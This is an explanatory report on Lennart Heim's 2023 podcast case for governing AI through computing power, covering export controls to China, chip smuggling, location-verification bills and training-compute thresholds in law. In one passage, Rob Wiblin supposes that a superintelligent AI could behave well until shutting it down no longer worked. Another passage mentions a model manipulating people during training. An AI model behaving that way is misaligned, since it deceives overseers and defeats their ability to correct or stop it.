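# Lennart Heim's 2023 interview on governing AI through computing power

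## The interview and Heim's case for governing AI through chips

On 22 June 2023, the 80,000 Hours Podcast released episode 155, an interview of about three hours with the researcher Lennart Heim. The host was Rob Wiblin, head of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Heim discussed compute governance, which means using control over AI computing hardware, or knowledge of who has it, to influence how people develop and use AI. Wiblin and Harris (2023) published the full transcript in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. In their introduction, they suggested that limiting access to supercomputers might be the best available way to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

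Heim was then a research fellow on the policy team at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). His background was in computer engineering, which he thought AI policy badly lacked. He also advised Epoch, a group that forecasts AI progress. He later moved to RAND, the American policy research institute. An undated author note, Just Security's *Lennart Heim*, describes him as leading compute research in RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. GovAI's undated staff profile, *Lennart Heim*, lists him as an associate information scientist at RAND, a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School and an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

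The episode came three months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and eight months after the United States began to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions meant that compute governance was already happening, as Heim remarked, though he thought governments had started it without knowing much about the technology.

Wiblin sorted the dangers of AI into misalignment (a system pursues goals at odds with those of its makers), misuse (a system does what its operator wants, and the result is harmful) and events moving too fast for institutions to handle. Heim declined to pick one. Taking chips away from a reckless developer prevents misuse by that developer, removes someone who might have carelessly built a misaligned system, and slows events a little. He called compute a blunt tool, partly because it affects all three dangers.

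### What goes into an AI model

Heim acknowledged that the field had no settled definition of compute. He used the word for both computing power and the hardware that supplies it, especially the specialised AI chips in data centres. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the compute used in a training run is measured in total FLOP. If 5,000 chips each sustained 100 trillion operations per second for six months, a plausible rate for chips of that time, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is close to the 10²⁵ that the transcript gives as roughly the training compute of GPT-4.

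Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model, as happens every time someone asks ChatGPT a question. A single training run uses a great deal of compute in a few months, but Heim pointed out that inference accounts for most of the world's AI computing because so many people use the finished systems.

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Data is the text, images or video from which the model learns. Algorithms are the methods, written as computer code, that turn data into a working model. A famous advance in algorithms is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Wiblin asked whether talent should be a fourth input. Heim replied that skilled people matter because they improve the data, algorithms and hardware, so he treated talent as a secondary input. He thought of AI development as a production function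 that turns inputs into a model with certain capabilities, so anyone who governs an input has some influence over the model.

### Why compute

Heim's argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve fairly regularly as developers train them with more compute and data. Developers had acted on this finding, and by Heim's account the compute used to train leading systems had been doubling every six months, a thousandfold increase in five years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles only about every two years by his figure, which is a five- or sixfold increase over the same period. Developers have to make up the difference with more chips and more money, and few can. Heim estimated that fewer than ten data centres in the world could train the largest systems of 2023. If more compute produces more capable models, and only a few places have enough of it, then whoever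 governs those places can govern the most capable models.

As Heim said, that conclusion assumes other things are equal, and a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues developed the argument at length eight months after the interview, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They also point to specialised systems that have impressive abilities but need far less compute than frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Compute governance is therefore a way to govern frontier models, but it could miss a small model built for one dangerous purpose.

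Compute is also the easiest of the three inputs for a government to control. Algorithms and data are files, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Heim illustrated this with the keyboard shortcut for copy and paste. Much of the data is also on the open internet, where anyone can collect it again. But a chip is a physical object, so its maker can refuse to sell it and a customs officer can stop it at a border. While it runs one job at full capacity, nobody can use it for another. Heim called this property excludability.

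Denying people chips does more to limit who can make a model than who can have one. Sastry and colleagues note that trained models, like data and algorithms, can be shared without being used up. Once a developer publishes a model or someone steals it, refusing to sell chips does little to stop it from spreading, although each new owner still needs hardware to run it.

The property also has to be enforced, and in 2023 nobody kept track of where AI chips went. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up there. Remote access is a bigger problem for the theory than smuggling, because preventing people from owning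 chips doesn't prevent them from using chips owned by others.

Heim argued that computing power is quantifiable as well as excludable. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how fast they are, can work out the most operations the company could have performed in a given month, and from that the largest model it could have trained. Data is harder to quantify. A developer can say that a dataset holds 700 gigabytes, but a gigabyte of Wikipedia is more useful for training than a gigabyte of Reddit, and researchers have no agreed scale for quality. Some developers train on Wikipedia twice and try to exclude the forum 4chan. Algorithms are even harder to quantify because they are ideas. It is hard to say how much the transformer improved on earlier designs, and predicting it would have been harder.

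The measure is rough. A chip performs more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones, so the same chip can have several speeds, and AI developers had been moving towards numbers with fewer bits. Memory and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data, also matter. An upper limit on total operations also doesn't show how the owner used them. The same chips and hours could have gone into one large model, ten small ones, or answering customers' questions. Heim's claim, though, was that compute is easier to quantify than data or algorithms, and that seems right.

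Sastry and colleagues add that large-scale training is detectable. It often needs thousands of chips in one data centre that uses a lot of electricity, and such a facility is difficult to hide.

### The supply chain

Wiblin had expected Heim to mention another advantage, that very few companies make advanced chips. Heim agreed that this was true, but called it a "state of affairs", whereas excludability and quantifiability were "fundamental features". Those features follow from chips being physical objects and would remain even if a hundred new manufacturers appeared tomorrow. He considered the industry's concentration convenient and thought it could in theory change, though he did not expect that soon.

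The supply chain Heim described in 2023 begins with Nvidia, which designs the chips but does not manufacture them. Nvidia sends its designs to a fabrication plant, or fab, usually one owned by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Heim put TSMC's share of the market for cutting-edge chips at about 90 per cent and named Samsung and Intel as the other important manufacturers. The fab prints the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. TSMC or another contractor then separates and mounts the chips, a step called packaging, and the finished product goes back to Nvidia for sale.

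A fab needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a very short wavelength, to print the finest circuits. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Japanese firms tried to develop the same technology and, according to Heim, lost billions on it.

This gives governments several places to intervene, some of them not obvious. The United States does not build ASML's machines, but American companies supply software and lasers for them, and Washington can threaten to withhold those. Stealing a machine would not help a rival very much, because ASML's buyers also get a team of engineers who more or less live at the fab to keep the machine running, and only a handful of people have the necessary skill. Wiblin pointed out that a regulator would find it easier to deal with four countries (the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan) and a few companies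 than with a hundred of each.

The same division of labour was in place in December 2026. *The Chip of the Iceberg* (EMC², 2026) describes Nvidia as a company without factories that sends its designs as computer files to TSMC for manufacturing and still depends on ASML as well. The post is a polemic about American policy that mainly warns that China is making a machine of its own. It is unclear how far along China is, because the subtitle says China "quietly built" the machine while the text says it "is now building" one.

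Heim's distinction would matter if the Chinese machine worked and Chinese fabs began to produce cutting-edge chips in quantity. Those chips would be as easy to count as Nvidia's, and the Chinese government could withhold them from buyers, but the United States and its allies would have lost most of their influence. Compute would remain governable in principle, but the countries governing it in 2023 could no longer do so alone.

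### Which chips Heim meant

The chips Heim wanted to govern were "probably less than 1% of all chips". Governing every chip would be impractical, since they are also in phones, laptops and internet-connected light bulbs. Wiblin worried that a rule meant for AI would catch whole industries that have nothing to do with it, and that they would resent it. He called this bycatch. Heim agreed that it would be a problem if the rule covered compute in general.

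Specialisation makes the smaller target possible. A laptop's central processor can do almost any calculation, but none especially fast. Graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games, do the same few operations over and over, many at a time. Training a neural network involves much the same mathematics, so researchers took up GPUs, and manufacturers then adapted them further. The data-centre versions run at around 500 watts and need active cooling, which no phone could provide. Wiblin guessed that each stage of specialisation had brought a gain of ten to a hundred times. Heim agreed that the gap was of that order, with some reservations about the details. Someone using ordinary processors instead might need a hundred times as many.

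The 1 per cent figure is an estimate made in conversation, and it refers to the number of chips. When Wiblin asked whether it also held for computing power, Heim said the share would be larger because these chips are so much faster. The objection about bycatch, though, depends on the number of devices, which determines how many owners a rule would affect.

Among AI chips, Heim cared only about large clusters. Some critics had been sharing pictures of flags that showed a GPU and a dare to come and take it. He replied that he had no interest in anyone's single GPU, or even in hundreds, and perhaps not in thousands. His concern began at roughly 5,000 working together. A cluster of that size is physically unusual because its chips have to exchange data constantly and very fast over cables of limited length, so they need to sit close together in a building with enough power and cooling. Heim guessed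 that fewer than a hundred actors in the world, and probably fewer than thirty, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. Wiblin suggested that "supercomputer regulation" would be a better name, and Heim adopted it. Sastry and colleagues later formally recommended the same limit, excluding small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI from governance.

### What a government can do with compute

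Heim named three uses, one of which is learning who has chips, where the chips are and what their owners do with them. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, already have some of this information. They bill by the number of chips and the hours of use, so they know how much computing power each customer used. They generally do not know what the customer ran, and their business depends on not knowing. Netflix rents its computing from Amazon, a direct competitor in video, because Amazon cannot see what Netflix runs.

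Another use is distribution. Britain and the United States had begun to give academics more compute, which Heim welcomed as a counterweight to the large companies, and a government can also steer chips away from careless developers. The remaining use is enforcement, which for Heim included refusing to supply chips and shutting down systems already in use. If an AI system were running a disinformation campaign, he wanted the police to have a direct line to the cloud provider, who could stop it at once without waiting for the legal process. That would extend compute governance from training to inference. Wiblin objected that a superintelligent system that foresaw the shutdown would behave well until shutting it down would no longer stop it.

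Withholding chips appears in Heim's account under both distribution and enforcement. Sastry and colleagues, who rename the three uses visibility, allocation and enforcement, draw the line more clearly. Allocation in their sense is influence over which AI systems people build, when, and who builds them. Enforcement is making sure that developers comply with rules. They also fill in each heading with possible mechanisms:

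- For visibility, they discuss compulsory reports of training compute and an international register of AI chips.
- For allocation, the options run from favouring beneficial projects to changing the overall pace of AI progress, or pooling resources in one joint project.
- For enforcement, one idea is to limit physically how many chips can be networked together, and another is to require several parties to agree before a risky training run can start.

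The paper has nineteen authors, from OpenAI, GovAI and several universities, who say they disagree about which of these mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Some of the mechanisms were already in pilot projects in 2024, while others still needed basic research. The authors also warn of harm to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and a dangerous concentration of power. Wiblin and Heim had agreed in the interview that surveillance and authoritarianism mattered, but left them for another episode.

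By June 2023 Heim had changed his mind about how much compute governance could do. He said people used to talk about it as a self-sufficient regime that would solve the whole problem of governing AI, but he had come to see it as a tool to be used with other policies. A regulator can decide to look closely at every training run above a certain size, but it can't learn from counting chips what to look for or what to do on finding it. Other people have to supply the tests for dangerous capabilities and the standards for a responsible developer. The 2024 paper likewise describes compute as "not the whole story of AI governance". Specialised military AI, for example, may need so little compute that other approaches will have to deal with the risk. This claim is more modest and easier to defend, but it also means that compute governance can work as designed and still achieve little if the policies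 it is meant to support are missing.

Wiblin argued that if the trends of 2023 continued, cheaper chips and better algorithms would let people train really dangerous models on home computers in about ten years, and rules for a few supercomputers would no longer reach them. Heim's case therefore depends on whether governments can keep advanced chips from those they mean to exclude, whether the compute that goes into a model still indicates which models need attention, and how long this approach can last before something else has to replace it.

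## Whether export controls can keep advanced chips from China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department introduced export controls that block sales to China of AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. Heim thought the government needed both restrictions, because it gains little by withholding chips if China can make its own. The reasons officials gave were China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, its military use of AI, and its use of computer vision against the Uighurs.

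Heim was more confident about the controls on chipmaking equipment than about the ban on finished chips, which he called "more debatable" but supported overall. He liked that the equipment controls preserve dependence between countries, because countries that rely on each other for chips have to talk about what they make with them. People in the United States kept answering proposals to regulate AI or slow it down with "But China", and he thought the controls weakened that reply. He would have preferred treaties. He said he was no expert on China and had come to the subject only because it involved chips.

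### The interconnect limit

Officials had to write a chip rule that covered AI chips but not ordinary ones. A limit on computing speed alone would have covered gaming cards immediately and, Heim guessed, a MacBook within five years. So they added a condition on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters in large clusters but hardly at all for gaming. The ban covered only fast chips with an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions.

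Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers a version of its chip with the same computing speed and an interconnect of about 400 gigabytes per second. Heim put the penalty for training a frontier model on such chips at 10 per cent, or "maybe 30%, if you're really lucky". Anyone who thought AI was really important would accept that, so he wanted a penalty of tenfold or more. The rule also had no ceiling on computing speed for chips that stayed under the interconnect limit, so Nvidia could keep making the Chinese versions faster. Wiblin asked whether China's largest training runs would fall steadily further behind American ones, and Heim said they would not under the rules of the time.

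Commerce closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the interconnect condition, so slowing a chip's connection no longer exempted it from the rule. The new rule set limits on total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and on that performance relative to the chip's area.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, an undated paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimates that 790,000 of the slowed-down chips were sold to China before the 2023 ban. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the revision. Heim, by then at RAND, returned to the subject in the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, whose listed topics include regulatory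 oversights that had let China narrow the gap.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. It computes much more slowly than an H100 but has fast memory, which makes it useful for inference. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the United States blocked them in April 2025.

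### Why the controls should matter more each year

Wiblin asked why China couldn't train GPT-4 on older chips by running them for longer. Heim agreed that it could, and he did not expect the controls to have much effect in 2023, but he claimed that they get "exponentially more effective over time". Developers keep building larger clusters and the chips keep improving, so a country with no access to new chips has to make up for both trends by adding more old ones.

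At his growth rates, the effect could be large. If the compute used in a frontier training run doubles every six months, it grows to 2⁸ = 256 times its original level in four years. If chips become twice as good every two years, they are four times as good by then. A developer with the newest chips would therefore need 256 ÷ 4 = 64 times as many as before, while one with only the old chips would need 256 times as many. CSIS estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips. Starting from that number, the two developers would need 1.6 million and 6.4 million chips, assuming that training takes the same length of time.

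Everyone has to find 64 times as many chips, and the controls add only a further factor of four. That factor depends on how fast chips improve, not on how fast training runs grow. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. That figure measures sales rather than training runs, but if training runs grew at the same rate, they would need about 40 times as much compute after four years. That would take ten times as many new chips or 40 times as many old ones. The disadvantage would still be fourfold but much easier to bear, because a million old chips are easier to find than 6.4 million.

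CSIS also argues that a country with less total compute than the United States can still train a frontier model if one developer has enough of it. It judged that China could already match the largest American clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, by combining smuggled, slowed-down and domestic chips. It expects this to stop working when training a single model takes millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. So Heim's claim could be right about the long run even if the controls appeared to fail for several years.

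The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers have nothing better than chips from four years ago. In practice, they can buy Chinese chips, smuggled chips, and any American chips the US government allows, or they can rent chips in other countries.

### Chinese chips

Huawei is the main Chinese maker of AI chips, and nobody outside the company seems to know how many it makes. AI Frontiers reports that the Trump administration estimated Huawei's capacity for 2025 at 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis said about 800,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes the higher number for 2025, then two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even at those volumes, Huawei's output would amount to only 5 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

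Chip quality explains much of this. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group, argued for tighter controls before a Senate committee in June 2026. Feith (2026) says in *AI and the American Dream* that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times by 2027. On those figures, a Chinese developer who relies on Huawei already faces a larger penalty than the fourfold one in the calculation.

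The equipment controls are probably a large part of the reason. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine circuits with older machines by exposing the same wafer several times. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that, for SMIC's most advanced process, costs are 40 to 50 per cent higher than TSMC's and the share of chips that work is only about a third of TSMC's. This supports Heim's greater confidence in this half of the policy. But the controls have gaps, and Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China large amounts of other chip-making equipment, along with parts and servicing.

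### Legal sales and smuggling

The Trump administration changed its policy on legal sales to China several times. It blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department considers each application separately, and China may buy at most half as many of each chip as American customers have bought.

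The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), calculates that the rule would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s, assuming that Americans bought 85 per cent of the two million Nvidia had sold. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that sales at that limit would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026. But Feith reports that none had arrived by April. CSIS's *Export Controls* adds that Nvidia had licences for limited quantities and expected no meaningful shipments soon, because both Washington and Beijing were restricting them.

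Smuggling has done more damage to the controls. Epoch AI estimated its scale in two ways. The first used indictments and news reports to count chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains, and gave a central figure of about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The second multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by how much each sells, and gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's AI compute.

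The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of cases do. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of them from one American prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. Customs records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

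The central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, which leaves China far from parity. But that amount is comparable to the total compute that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. CSIS argues that what matters is whether one Chinese developer can gather enough chips, and if that is right, smuggling on this scale is a serious problem for the controls. Many of the smuggled chips are also recent Nvidia models, so their owners avoid the disadvantages of using older ones.

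### Enforcement inside the chip

Governments might track chips with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware that limit how the chip is used or prove something about it. Heim pointed out that such mechanisms already exist. An iPhone runs only Apple's operating system, and some printers don't work with another company's ink. Because Nvidia designs so many of the world's AI chips, a mechanism in its products would cover most of the compute that matters.

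Heim's cautionary example also came from Nvidia. During a cryptocurrency boom, miners were buying up the graphics cards that gamers wanted, so Nvidia added firmware that recognised one kind of mining and slowed the card down. It worked for a while, but then Nvidia accidentally published a version without the limit, and users eventually found ways round it. Heim drew two lessons. The first was that AI training would be harder to recognise, because it takes many forms and a developer could disguise it, whereas Nvidia knew exactly which calculation to look for. The second was that security is hard. He summarised this roughly as "everything eventually gets broken", though some protections cost more to break than others. A government would spend far more on the problem than a miner would.

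Heim said policymakers "just always love hardware" and assume it will work. If the United States sold China powerful chips and relied on a built-in limit to restrict them, one successful attack could release the full power of all of them. He preferred to reuse tested security methods and to check that built-in mechanisms were still working, by inspecting data centres if necessary. He also preferred to keep chips with cloud companies, whose customers never touch the hardware. He was more excited about mechanisms that let a chip's owner prove something, such as the size of a training run, than about ones that slow chips down.

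The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is closer to the kind he favoured. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether they have been diverted. The department could choose among several methods, including inspections, statements by the companies and location signals. Location checks usually measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

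Heim's warning applies less strongly here than to a built-in speed limit. A smuggler who defeats a location check gets a chip that nobody can find, which is the situation today without the law. The check would still make smuggling harder for anyone who can't defeat it. The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that they could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips, so surprise visits would be better.

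The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. It was one of three on chip exports that lawmakers wanted to attach to the annual defence bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to include the three bills. Another of the three would bar sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months.

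### Chips that never enter China

A location check can't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that is legally in Malaysia. American rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026. A worse gap appeared in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule without formally replacing it. According to Feith, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could then buy whole servers of Blackwell chips, and the Commerce Department did not say clearly until 31 May 2026 that they needed a licence.

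A Commerce Department rule on renting computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each, far below the 5,000 chips at which Heim's concern began. Operators can't avoid the rule by dividing the work among linked data centres, and those already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

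It is too early to see the effect, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, models it. The research firm compares the computing power installed in the United States with that available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In its model, if Washington enforces the ban on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the American lead in 2027 rises from sixfold to twelvefold. Under a more permissive policy that sends Chinese customers to American cloud companies, the lead peaks at sevenfold that year.

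The lead in 2030 depends on how quickly Chinese factories expand production. If they expand slowly, it is 17-fold under the strict policy and fivefold under the permissive one. If they expand quickly, those figures fall to fivefold and threefold. Withholding American chips therefore has the most effect when China cannot make its own, which is why Heim wanted both halves of the controls.

### The arguments for and against

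Feith argues for tight controls on the grounds that China is short of advanced chips. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that the shortage holds them back, and Feith argues that smugglers would not take such risks if China had plenty of chips. Critics reply that controls push China to become self-sufficient. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls, so it would pursue its own chips anyway. This is persuasive about Beijing's intentions, but it doesn't show how much more money and effort China has put into chipmaking because of the controls. The executives' complaints also don't show that Chinese models are falling further behind.

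Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes the best economic case for loosening controls. Strict controls make sense if a lead of a few years could bring a permanent advantage. If AI progress has levelled off, they mostly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese rivals. The article wrongly said in February 2026 that progress had levelled off. By June Feith was citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason for urgency, and by December Rhodium Group thought that models able to build their successors without human help might be near. Continued progress favours tighter controls by the article's own reasoning.

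Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smugglers get round the controls, that better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and that countries gain as much from using AI widely as from having the best model. This argument holds even if progress continues. Its main example, DeepSeek, is weak because the company probably used chips bought while the interconnect limit was still in force. Chatham House would keep chip controls and add compute thresholds, limits on the use of finished models and identity checks on cloud customers, which is close to Heim's view of compute as one tool among several.

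China's response to permitted chip sales is the most useful evidence for judging between the two camps. Supporters argue that sales keep China dependent on American technology, but when the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, China restricted imports of it, and the H200 met resistance too. Feith suggests that some officials wanted to force Chinese developers to use Huawei chips, and that others were holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by smuggling and renting. Whichever explanation is right, permission to buy did not by itself create the dependence that supporters had promised. If the new rule and the defence bill make smuggling and renting much harder, Chinese demand for legal American chips will be a better test.

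## Whether the size of a training run shows which models need oversight

Export controls are meant to keep advanced chips away from certain people entirely. The 2023 proposal for everyone else was to let them have the chips but monitor the largest training runs. It starts with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra rules apply. In the interview Wiblin and Harris published, Heim described two kinds of licence that could accompany the threshold.

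A developer would need a licence before training. No model exists at that stage, so the regulator could only judge the company. Heim compared this licence to a driver's licence. The finished model would need its own licence before release, granted if tests found no dangerous abilities. Cloud companies would refuse to run an unlicensed model.

Licensing developers is harder to justify. Heim admitted that asking permission before training was "a weird way of regulating", because it makes sense only if a model can do harm just by existing. For example, someone might steal it, or it might start manipulating people during training. He thought most people would be content with a rule against deploying dangerous models. Wiblin also raised the complaint that licences would protect the leading AI companies from new competitors. Heim replied that only a handful of companies train such large models,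 which should reassure small firms unless they hope to become large.

When Wiblin asked how anyone would enforce this, Heim called it an open question. He wanted a registry, voluntary at first, of everyone with more than 5,000 AI chips. He also wanted cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do, and to cut off any who became dangerous. A regulator would then deal with a few cloud companies instead of every developer. Developers could still move abroad, but export rules might limit chips to countries that enforce the same standards.

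### What 5,000 chips can do

Heim's rule of thumb was that a training run at the threshold takes about 5,000 chips for six months. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 as 312 trillion FLOP per second. If the chips average 40 per cent of that speed, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds, the total is

5,000 × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (1.58 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

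This is roughly the training compute of GPT-4. But a rule based on the number of chips and months goes out of date quickly. At the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, 5,000 H100s would reach the same total in about two months, and 100,000 would reach it in about three days. A regulator looking for customers who rent thousands of chips for half a year would miss such a run, so a registry has to record computing power as well as the number of chips.

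### What outsiders can check

A cloud company's bills show how much computing power each customer used, but not what they used it for. Heim thought the amount alone would be very useful, because a regulator could ignore anyone who never had enough compute to cross the threshold.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, that cloud companies could treat tens of thousands of chips on a fast network as evidence of a large training run. Data traffic between the chips would help distinguish training from other work. But a developer could split a run between several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. The Commission would also need help from other governments, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

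Heim favoured chips that could prove the size of a training run, and he recommended Yonadav Shavit's paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way to do this. As Erben and colleagues describe it, chips would log their own activity, inspectors would check the logs regularly, and governments would track the chips through the supply chain. A company would then have to account for all the training its chips could have done, perhaps by proving that it had trained one particular large model.

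But companies also use chips for work other than training. A company that used half its compute to answer customers or simulate the climate would have to prove that this half was not training. Heim said nobody had solved this problem. Two years later, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology for Shavit's full system was not yet available.

The problem may be getting harder, because developers increasingly run models as part of training them. An early example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to figures in the Commission study, it used about 500 times as much compute to choose a move as to learn from it. An inspector could easily have mistaken most of its training for ordinary use.

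Heim also mentioned a compute bank, which would make most of these checks unnecessary. A new international agency would manage data centres around the world and decide who could use them to train frontier models, much as a nuclear fuel bank controls access to fuel. This would give one institution a veto over the most advanced AI research, and Heim said he was not claiming it was a good idea.

### What became law

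Governments adopted the threshold but not the licences. Four sets of rules use it:

| Rules | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Notify the government, report on security, share test results | Biden issued it in October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
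| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with more duties for companies with high revenue | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with a revenue test | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Became law in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |

None of these rules requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. The EU Act goes furthest because it requires companies to test their models and reduce the risks as well as report. Its threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A company can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a smaller model that it considers just as capable. California's legislature had earlier passed another bill with a threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, according to the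 law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

Biden's order came closest to Heim's registry and customer checks. It required companies to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, and it is 64 times the peak speed of the 5,000 A100s in Heim's example. Both requirements ended when the order was revoked. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the EU's AI Act authorizes regulators to demand customer checks or data from cloud companies. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies depends on who the customer is, but its purpose is export control.

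Under the EU Act, a company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues think a company should count as knowing this when it commits chips to the main training run, usually days or weeks before the run begins. Several months earlier, the company can only guess at the total compute, and after training it is too late to prevent anything. But Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the Act requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the European market, so a company could keep improving a model for its own use without anyone outside knowing.

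Companies calculate the total themselves. They can multiply the number of chips by the time and the average speed, as in the calculation above. Or they can multiply the number of parameters (the values that a model adjusts as it learns) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), and then by six, since each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In data from Epoch AI, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is small compared with the factor of ten between the thresholds in these laws. Erben and colleagues would require both figures, because a false figure is harder to hide if it has to match the other.

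### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend the threshold as a first filter, without claiming that every model above it is dangerous or that every model below it is safe. Crossing it should oblige a developer to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results should then help decide which precautions are necessary. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but they can't be run before the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate training compute in advance. Compute is also easy to measure, and training runs that use more of it cost more, so the rules mostly apply to companies that can afford to comply.

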